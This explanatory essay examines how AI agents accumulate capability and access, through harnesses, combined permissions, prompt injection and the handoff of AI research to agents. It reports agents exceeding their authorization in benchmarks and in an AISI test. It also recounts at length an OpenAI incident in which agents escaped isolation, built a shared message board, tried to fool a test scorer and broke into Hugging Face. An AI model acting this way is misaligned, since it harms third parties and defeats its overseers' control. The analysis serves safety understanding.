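In 42% of the conversations that required a change to the shop's database, the plain agent made no change at all, though it rarely failed to look up what it needed. In one example, it agreed with the customer on a return and an exchange and then did neither. A list of unfinished tasks fixes this mistake. More information did not help in the same way. When the harness kept the whole skill library in the model's context throughout and let the model decide when to use it, the success rate was 65.6%, well below that of the version with no skills.

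In the same paper, Yu and colleagues gave four other models the bare harness and found no clear benefit. Success changed by +5.2, −0.3, −0.6 and +0.9 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. This is probably because the bare harness contained nothing learned from experience. The benefit in the first experiment seems to come from knowing what to track, since its record of open requests came from a memory that an AI system had revised repeatedly after studying the agent's failures at this kind of work.

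The most useful thing to track also depended on the setting. Displaying open requests added 17.3 points in the shop but had no measurable effect in a similar test with an airline. Checking each change before the agent made it added 13.5 points for the airline and 0.7 in the shop. A developer who had tested either mechanism in only one setting could have dismissed it.

Experience also helps within a single long job. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. An agent that worked continuously and kept its files and notes scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. In a separate test on 42 tasks, raising the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could already keep notes in files.

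### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on one benchmark may represent far more progress than a ten-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Take a model trained with an amount of computing power C, and measure its score with the improvement added. Then estimate how much computing power, C′, it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

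CEG = C′ / C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, math and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power, so the tools helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Retrieving similar text from a database helped more than a 43-fold increase would have on one test of predicting the next word, but it helped less on others. An agent harness helped more than a 10-fold increase would have on a programming test, though running the model with it cost about 80 times as much.

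"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Teaching a model to use one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for accumulation because few organizations can afford to train a leading model, but many can afford to add tools to one.

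These figures come from an earlier generation of models and were rough even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published comparisons, which often gave only a lower bound. They had little confidence in any single estimate. A calculator that matches 20 times the training compute on arithmetic doesn't help with a history question, while extra training tends to help with everything. Equivalent training compute also fails as a measure for many of the tools that agents now use. No amount of training will give a model the contents of a private file or let it click a button, so the equivalent compute would be infinite.

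They left open how much several enhancements add up to, and whether the gains hold as models grow.

### Do the gains add, multiply or shrink?

In the shop experiment, the gains from the skills and the record of open requests roughly added up. The skills alone added 2.0 points, the record alone added 23.9, and the two together added 25.4, close to the sum of 25.9. In the airline test, the skills added 1.5 points, the record added 4.0, and the two together added 8.5. All three airline figures are within the noise, so they are not good evidence that the combination adds more than the sum of its parts.

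Wang and colleagues found a result much closer to all-or-nothing. They tested HyMem with Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and several steps of reasoning. The full system answered 32.0% correctly. Removing either memory management or the separate workspace for hard subproblems cut the score to 13.4%, close to the 11.8% scored by a plain tool-using agent with the same model. Neither part added much without the other, so this is an example of the missing-part effect from the arithmetic of joint requirements. It is only one result, with one model, and the plain agent differs from HyMem in more than these two parts.

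The effects were smaller on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research in a fixed collection of documents. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4, removing memory management lowered the score by 9.0 points, and removing the separate workspace lowered it by 5.0. Because the model and the benchmark both changed, we can't say which one made the effects smaller.

A harness can also help a stronger model more than a weaker one. Putting DeepSeek-V4 in a plain loop with tools doubled its GAIA score from 28.3% to 56.6%. The same loop did nothing overall for Qwen3-32B, which scored about 12% with or without tools. (The paper gives that model's average without tools as 18.9%, but its scores at each difficulty level imply about 12%.) A developer who had tested the loop on the weaker model would have learned almost nothing about its effect on the stronger one.

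On average across Zhou and colleagues' 22 benchmarks, the benefits of harnesses show little sign of fading as models improve. They should fade if harnesses mainly made up for the weaknesses of poor models.

| Model | Without tools | With the harness | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 45.4 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.3 | 50.9 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.8 | 56.5 | 20% |
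| GPT-6 Sol | 52.7 | 64.3 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | 70.2 | 25% |

The harness adds about the same number of points for strong and weak models. Strong models have fewer points left to gain, so the harness closes a larger share of their remaining gap.

The stronger model gained less from one tool and more from another, though. On questions where the 8B model used the object finder, its accuracy was 14.3 points higher than without tools. For GPT-6 Astra the difference was only 4.3 points, probably because Astra can already see most of the objects. On questions where the models opened a web page, the 8B model gained 20.7 points and Astra gained 33.4. The models chose when to use each tool, so these differences don't cleanly measure the tools' effects. A plausible explanation is that better models need less help with things they can learn to do themselves, but they still have to read a page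 to know what is on it, and they make better use of it once they have.

Memory built from one model's failures can also improve other models. Yu and colleagues built their shop memory from the failures of Doubao-2.0-Pro, a mid-sized model, and gave it unchanged to stronger ones. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 72.4% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58.3% to 76.1%. The airline memory added only one point to Opus 5's score, which was already 89.5%. Gains have to shrink near the top of a benchmark, however much the component could help on harder work.

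### From benchmark points to a threshold

Most of these results are modest and roughly additive, but averages can hide large jumps on individual tasks, so they are a bad guide to how smoothly capabilities will build up. The harness added 12.6 points to Qwen3-VL-32B's average over the 22 benchmarks, but on one that asks for a box around every object of a given kind, the score went from 1.8 to 31.6. On several others it hardly moved. Yu and colleagues report an even larger difference on a family of eight office tasks on assessing risk. The model solved none of them with a standard description of the procedure and seven with a better one, though this overstates the gain because the team had picked the better description by its results on those same tasks. *EdgeBench* shows the general pattern across 134 tasks. The average score rose along a very smooth curve as agents worked longer, while scores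 on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped.

Small gains also compound over longer projects. Suppose a project consists of ten desktop tasks in a row, and Claude Opus 5's chance of completing each task equals its OSWorld score in the harness it uses. If failures are independent, it would finish the project 16% of the time in Anthropic's agent and 51% of the time in the openJiuwen harness.

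None of this shows that enough additions would eventually make an agent capable of a takeover. Ma and colleagues argue that their harness adds no new basic abilities to the model. Its auditor can catch a wrong answer and send the executor back to try again, but it can't supply a skill that the model lacks. On several kinds of short analytical task, the harness helped little or made results worse. If a takeover required an ability that current models don't have, better record-keeping would not provide it, though a tool might if someone had built that ability into it. The benchmarks also didn't include anyone trying to notice the agent and shut it down.

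These results are a reason to distrust safety tests of single components. A test of HyMem's memory in a system without the separate workspace would have found almost no effect, and a test of Opus 5 in one harness would have understated its performance in another by ten points. Such a test can show that an agent can do something dangerous, but if the agent fails, the harness may just have been missing a part.

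Almost all of these experiments also held access fixed while they varied the software, so they provide little evidence of how much extra permissions help. The one hint comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave their agents full administrator rights on the test machines. Even their baseline, Qwen 3.7-Plus in an ordinary harness, scored 51.8% on WeaveBench. The best official result was 41.2%, from Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness with an ordinary user account. The model and the account both differed, and nobody has tested how much of the gap came from the account.

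## How do permissions combine?

Two permissions together can allow something that neither allows alone. An assistant that can read its owner's private files can't leak them unless it can also contact someone, for example by email. If it has both permissions, it can leak the files even though nobody gave it permission to do that. Such combinations can also have more serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their permission to install software to create a communication network, and then broke into another company's systems.

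### Authorized steps, unauthorized result

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the general problem *semantic privilege escalation*. An agent makes a sequence of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each call is authorized, but the combined effect of the sequence,

effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ),

goes beyond what the person who granted the permissions meant to authorize. In ordinary privilege escalation, an attacker exploits a software flaw to gain rights they shouldn't have. Here the software works exactly as designed.

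Many permission systems check each call separately, for example whether an agent may read a particular file or send email. A check with no memory must give the same answer to the same call, whatever the agent did before. Suppose it lets an agent read a salary file and then write a summary for the owner, and also lets it read a news site and then email a customer. It must then also let the agent read the salary file and email the customer, because it allows both of those calls. To block that sequence without blocking one of the useful ones, the system needs a record of what the agent read earlier.

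Inspecting the text of the email helps a little. A filter could catch a list of salaries but would easily miss a reworded version. To detect reworded versions reliably, it would need a record of where the information came from.

Even a check with a perfect record of past events requires information about what the owner intended, which owners rarely state explicitly. Someone who asks an agent to sort out an invoice may or may not want it to pay the bill. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take there.

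*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the term "unsafe action chains" for actions that look harmless individually but cause serious damage together. It criticizes most earlier surveys that sort threats by component for treating memory, tools and the model as isolated risks, when the worst problems often arise from interactions between them.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

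The best-known example involves three permissions that almost any office assistant would need. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider might control, and the ability to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because language models take in everything as one stream of text and can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions that somebody else put in a web page or an email. Willison named this problem *prompt injection*.

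Suppose an assistant summarizes its owner's inbox, and a stranger sends an email instructing it to collect private messages and forward them. What the stranger can achieve depends on the assistant's permissions.

| The assistant can | Result |
|---|---|
| Read private data and strangers' text | It may obey the stranger, but it can't send the data out |
| Read private data and send messages | The stranger's instruction never reaches it |
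| Read strangers' text and send messages | It may obey the stranger, but it has nothing private to send |
| Do all three | The stranger can get the private data |

A risk that requires several permissions appears when a team grants the last of them, whichever one that is. Adding outgoing email to an assistant that already reads the inbox creates the same risk as adding inbox access to one that already sends email, and in either case the team could truthfully say that it added one ordinary feature.

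Willison listed many cases of this from 2023 to 2025, affecting ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and other products. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who connect tools from different suppliers themselves. Counting tools doesn't help much, because a single tool can supply all three permissions. One connection to the code-sharing site GitHub could read public comments that anyone could write, read private code, and publish changes.

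Meta turned the example into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, it should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule is a little broader than Willison's warning, since it also covers an outsider who wants the agent to delete files or make a payment.

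A rule like this makes combinations much easier to check. An agent with 20 tools has 1,140 possible sets of three, which is more than anyone will review, and a twenty-first tool adds another 190. But a developer can ask Meta's three questions about each tool, which takes 60 answers, and then see whether the whole collection has all three properties. This only works for dangerous combinations that somebody has already identified.

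The additions to ChatGPT described earlier give it all three properties, since it can read company files, read web pages and send messages. An agent that asks a person before every message can still comply with Meta's rule, but a builder who changes the setting to "Never ask" removes that protection. The protection may be weak even when the agent does ask, because people often approve such requests by reflex, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

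Memory creates another gap. Chu describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that reads a document from a customer and stores a hidden instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund. The log of each session looks routine. A developer who applied Meta's rule to each session separately could miss this, unless they treated the agent's memory as untrustworthy input. Messages between agents create the same problem, because two agents that each have two of the properties can have all three between them.

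### How often agents exceed their authority

Semantic privilege escalation can happen without an attacker, when an agent goes too far simply because it is trying to finish a job. Tests published in 2026 found that this is common.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents carrying out tasks for a user exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The rate varied from 15.4% to 23.7% between models but only from 18.1% to 19.7% between harnesses. Reasoning effort made no significant difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. So software changes that can raise an agent's success rate by ten or twenty points may do very little to stop it from exceeding its authorization.

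Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not doing so directly harmed someone's safety or privacy. They completed the task in 1,209 of the roughly 1,300 runs in which they overstepped, so a user who checked only whether the work got done would have missed most of these cases.

At that rate, someone who delegated five independent tasks would have about a 66% chance of at least one overstep. But real tasks may be more or less tempting than the ones in the benchmark. The figure also covers every kind of overstep, including a single action that was plainly unauthorized, so it doesn't estimate how often authorized actions combine badly.

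The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lower rate, but its case involved real people. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026, in which the institute had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of 122 attempts (8%) at two challenges. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the runs involved seven models, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent made a sustained and possibly deceptive attempt to get a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

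Because so much of the behavior came from one model, the 8% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. The setup also made trouble more likely. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. But the setup also makes the case relevant here, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. They didn't have to break out of anything to reach those people, and they used their access in ways the institute hadn't meant to allow.

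### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger incident took place the same month. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a test program through one specified weakness. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions with them, and could remove confidential information. The investigators said that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two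 models involved in the attack, which is a bigger weakness. For events before July 7, the main source is OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet, but several things together made this hard.

| What the agents had | Why they had it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to install software from a shared internal store | Many tasks need extra software, and the store spared agents from fetching it from the internet | A place to leave notes for other agents |
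| Large budgets, with many agents running for days | OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do | Time for long projects |
| At least tens of thousands of agents | OpenAI was running several big experiments | Many attempts, and discoveries to share |
| Strong hacking skills, with the usual safeguards off | The purpose of the test was to measure those skills | The ability to find and use security flaws |
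| Training in persistence and teamwork | Both help with long, difficult work | A tendency to keep going and to help other agents |

The agents acted this way because some of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks the agents mentioned in messages to each other, 93% were from this unsolved set. An agent stuck on one of these tasks could do nothing useful except look for a way to cheat, and the software store was one of the few things it could reach.

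On July 8 an agent worked out that it could leave a note in the store where others would find it, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that an agent could do this with only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

The messages gave the agents much of what developers usually add to a harness. The board worked as a shared memory because it kept information after the agent that wrote it had stopped running. It also let agents delegate. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. OpenAI had not provided this kind of memory or teamwork for these tests, but the agents used their permission to install software to build both.

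Most of the agents' joint work went into fooling the program that scored the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check their records, so they could have submitted the answers at once and passed.

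By July 9, agents had used flaws in the software store to reach the internet. There they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and between July 11 and July 13 they combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of machines. OpenAI reported that the agents went from running code on one server to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

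About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board and had joined it at least four hours before the attack began. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope. They took part because they thought it would help the shared project and because they were inclined to help other agents.

METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. But it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful rather than distracting. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

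The number of agents probably mattered even before any cooperation began. If each agent independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking of leaving a note, 100 agents would produce at least one note about 10% of the time, and 10,000 agents almost certainly would. One note was enough, because every agent that looked in the right place could read it. The 1,200 agents that joined the board were still a small minority of those running.

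### Accumulation or one faulty boundary?

A simpler explanation for the break-in than the accumulation argument is that OpenAI relied on a boundary that didn't work. The message board and the main route to the internet both depended on the software store, which didn't keep users' activity separate and had serious security flaws. OpenAI eventually removed the store from this research environment. If it had done so in June, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened the way it did.

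OpenAI had already repaired the boundary once, which counts against this explanation. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the store since May, and in late June some of them gained administrator rights over it. On July 5 and 6, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. Early on July 8 agents were on the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board that worked differently. So no single flaw explains the incident, although the store as a whole might.

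A faulty store also wouldn't have mattered much if the agents weren't inclined to misuse it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The result makes OpenAI's own products look better, but it is the closest thing to an ablation published on the case. It suggests that the same model, given the same impossible tasks, would rarely have attacked anything if OpenAI had set it up differently. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

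The incident therefore seems to have required impossible tasks, persistent agents, time, weak instructions and a flawed shared service together. If removing any one of them would have prevented it, there is little point in asking which was the real cause. Most of them were there for sensible reasons, as the accumulation argument predicts. Even a strict policy of granting only what a task requires would often have allowed agents to install software.

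OpenAI attributes its models' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also says in its security advice that gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". It adds that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. Both statements about frequency may be true, because a particular combination can be very unlikely even when it is quite likely that some dangerous combination exists, especially with thousands of agents looking for one.

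But the case fits semantic privilege escalation only at the start. When agents built the first message board in May, they used credentials that OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability. The system allowed every step, but nobody had approved the resulting communication network. To break into Hugging Face, however, the agents used other people's credentials and attacked software flaws, as a human intruder would. A check on each action could in principle have stopped many of those steps. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested.

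This complicates the idea that people hand over access one permission at a time until an AI has enough for a takeover. OpenAI gave its agents enough access to reach the internet and Hugging Face on their own, though it had granted them neither for these tests. An estimate of an AI system's access therefore needs to include what the system could reach by breaking in. That depends on its skill, so the same permissions can be safe for one model and dangerous for a more capable one. Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to become its administrators again.

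The incident was also far from a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI shut the evaluation down once it understood what was happening. But the incident comes close to the state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe. Agents were writing files to the store by April 20, and a trigger came on May 12, when an agent needed a file it had no legitimate way to get and posted the first message on the board.

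People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the break-in. Around May 26 an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. They investigated again on July 5, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that agents talking to each other was significant. The accumulation argument gives us reason to expect this when people judge each sign separately. But the episode is also evidence against the strong claim that nobody could detect approaching danger even by looking for it, because several people had seen the signs.

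## Why do AI systems keep being given more access?

People give AI systems more access mainly because waiting for human approval takes time, and the delay matters more as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Habit also contributes, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests tends to stop reading them. Both pressures are easiest to see at the companies that build AI, where agents write most of the code. At one of these companies, safety reviewers read roughly one in a million records of what the agents do. But banks have refused to grant access, and people at AI companies still decide which models to release.

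### The slowest step

The economic pressure follows from Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying point about computers in 1967. Suppose AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AI is 100 times as fast as people, the overall gain depends heavily on how much of the work people keep.

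| Share of the work that AI does | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first 1% of the work makes the job about 1% faster. Automating the last 1% makes it twice as fast.

Automating the last human step saves no more time per project than automating an earlier one, but it increases a team's yearly output far more. If a research project has ten steps that each take a person one week, and automating any step saves 0.99 weeks, then automating the first raises the number of projects a team can finish in a year from 5.2 to 5.8. Automating the ninth raises it from 25 to 48, and automating the tenth raises it from 48 to 520. The pressure to remove the last human therefore falls mostly on organizations that repeat the same cycle or race against rivals. Someone who wants an agent to book one holiday faces less of it, because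 automating the last step saves them only as much time as automating the first.

AI companies repeat this cycle while racing one another. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that as a result each further step toward full automation brings a larger benefit than the last, and holding back becomes a greater disadvantage. They also quote Anthropic's expectation that once AI models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that believes this has a reason to automate the steps humans still do, even if the belief is wrong.

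Anthropic said that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, which it called an example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

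Pistillo and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If so, a session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of session delays, which would imply a smaller gain. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as showing that agents wait more than they work, which better fits Pistillo and colleagues' account. He also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle session costs little, and one employee can keep several going at once, so ending the waits might increase Anthropic's output by much less than fivefold.

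Amdahl's law also implies that automating the last human step speeds up work less if other bottlenecks remain. Suppose two of the ten weeks in the earlier example are a training run that AI can't shorten. Automating the last human step then raises the team's output from 17 projects a year to 25, instead of from 48 to 520. Pistillo and colleagues call computing power a clear limit on AI progress. They cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than today. They use this to argue that governments should watch how much computing power agents control, but the same limit also weakens their argument from Amdahl's law.

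Estimates differ on how much more AI companies could gain by making their staff more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress this way would take roughly ten times the improvement it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, which it argues would far more than double progress. It guesses that five times as fast would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, Anthropic's estimate implies that staff work accounts for about 51% of the time that progress takes, and Redwood's implies about 63%. Even infinitely fast staff would then speed up progress by a factor of only 2.1 or 2.7, respectively. These figures are crude because the law treats everything except staff work as fixed. Still, even doubling the rate of progress would matter a great deal to a company in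 a race.

### Who does, checks and decides

Pistillo and colleagues use the word *handoff* for the step-by-step delegation of AI research and development (R&D) to agents inside AI companies. They divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution means doing the work, such as writing research code and filtering training data. Review means watching agents for harmful behavior and checking what they produce. Decision-making means choosing what to research and approving steps that would be hard to reverse, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. The handoff would be complete when agents developed their own successors with no human directing, doing, checking or authorizing any of it.

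The companies' own reports supply nearly all the figures, which count quite different things.

| Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged (November 2026) | Authorship, including code that people directed or checked |
| OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (November 2026) | Agents' effort, useful or not |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (August 2026) | Tasks that Claude mostly completes while people supervise |
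| People at Anthropic read about 50 of 100,000 flagged records a week | Dedicated safety review on one internal platform |

Execution is the part of the work that has shifted to AI fastest. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's new code rose from low single-digit percentages before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. Staff have had good reasons to delegate more, since they correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though the exact level is uncertain because another copy of Claude judged the successes.

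Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, as reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction. At the next level, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Anthropic reported no category of work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

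So the rise from 1% to 26% in six months shows that people have stopped giving step-by-step instructions for much of the work, but not that they have stopped making the decisions. According to the detailed discussion in the handoff report, decision-making is the least advanced of the three functions, and senior staff and safety committees still give consequential approvals. The report's summary contradicts this by presenting the figure as meaning that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and release decisions to agents.

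Humans, in contrast, already review very little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read around 50, usually after AI has filtered and summarized them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that human reviewers see 0.0001% of agents' activity or less. For OpenAI's programming agents, they estimate that monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of activity to human reviewers.

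These percentages don't count the engineers who direct the agents and read some of their work as they go. The share would also be tiny if most activity was harmless and the monitors caught the rest. In Anthropic's test of planted commands, the automated check did far better than people. Neither company has published the share of serious problems that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, which would settle the matter. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the steps in which AI summarizes the flagged records and people review them.

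Slow review can become a reason to give agents more access. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read them all. The obvious remedy is to let AI agents stop suspicious runs or cut off access themselves. That might well be safer, but it would also give some agents power over the systems that control the others.

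Decisions are harder to hand over because they depend on judgment about what is worth doing, and Anthropic still sees Claude as well behind skilled people in that judgment, though the difference is shrinking. In a project published in April 2026 on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed and ran every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

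Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked AI models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so these results don't establish that Claude has better judgment in general. They still show why the case for leaving such choices to people may weaken, even before AI reaches the self-improvement that many researchers regard as a threshold.

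Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, one was that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The handoff report's claim that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028 has weaker support. It rests on an OpenAI progress report and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher, but that doesn't mean it plans to let that researcher approve its own releases.

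### How approval becomes a habit

In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with Claude, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. At the time, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anthropic described this as a "steady accumulation of trust".

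Some of the rise may not reflect growing trust. People who dislike delegating may give up on the product before they reach 750 sessions, and some users may have needed time to find the setting. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, so the study doesn't show that they stopped paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* likewise describes people who stop approving each step but intervene when something looks unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible and easy to undo, but it gives less protection against an action that is irreversible or looks routine.

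The same study found that autonomy grew smoothly across model releases, not only when better models came out. The longest Claude Code sessions went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch of work stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. A pause in AI development would therefore not necessarily stop access from growing, because users would still be catching up with what existing models can do.

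A clean record makes each new approval feel safer, and up to a point this is reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from past experience, puts the chance of a failure next time at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. The estimate is about 8% after ten uneventful approvals, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. Reading a request carefully takes about the same effort every time, so as the estimate falls, careful reading eventually stops seeming worthwhile.

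The formula applies only if the next request resembles the earlier ones. If the agent has since gained an email account or a connection to the payment system, the thousand uneventful approvals are evidence about a less dangerous setup. Even if the agent's access hasn't changed, a thousand good outcomes can't rule out a disaster that happens once in ten thousand actions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle breakup that killed all seven crew members. On earlier flights, engineers had found that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were damaged in ways the design did not allow for. The shuttles came back safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She stressed that the people involved were mostly following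 their organization's rules, so the disaster could happen without anyone being reckless.

Approving harmless commands by reflex doesn't quite fit Vaughan's account, because the user hasn't seen any warning sign to explain away. OpenAI's case comes closer, because staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in and advised that the test could go on. Vaughan's account would also require that earlier harmless oddities had made this one look normal, and we can't tell that from one episode. A team that had never thought about agents talking to each other might have made the same mistake.

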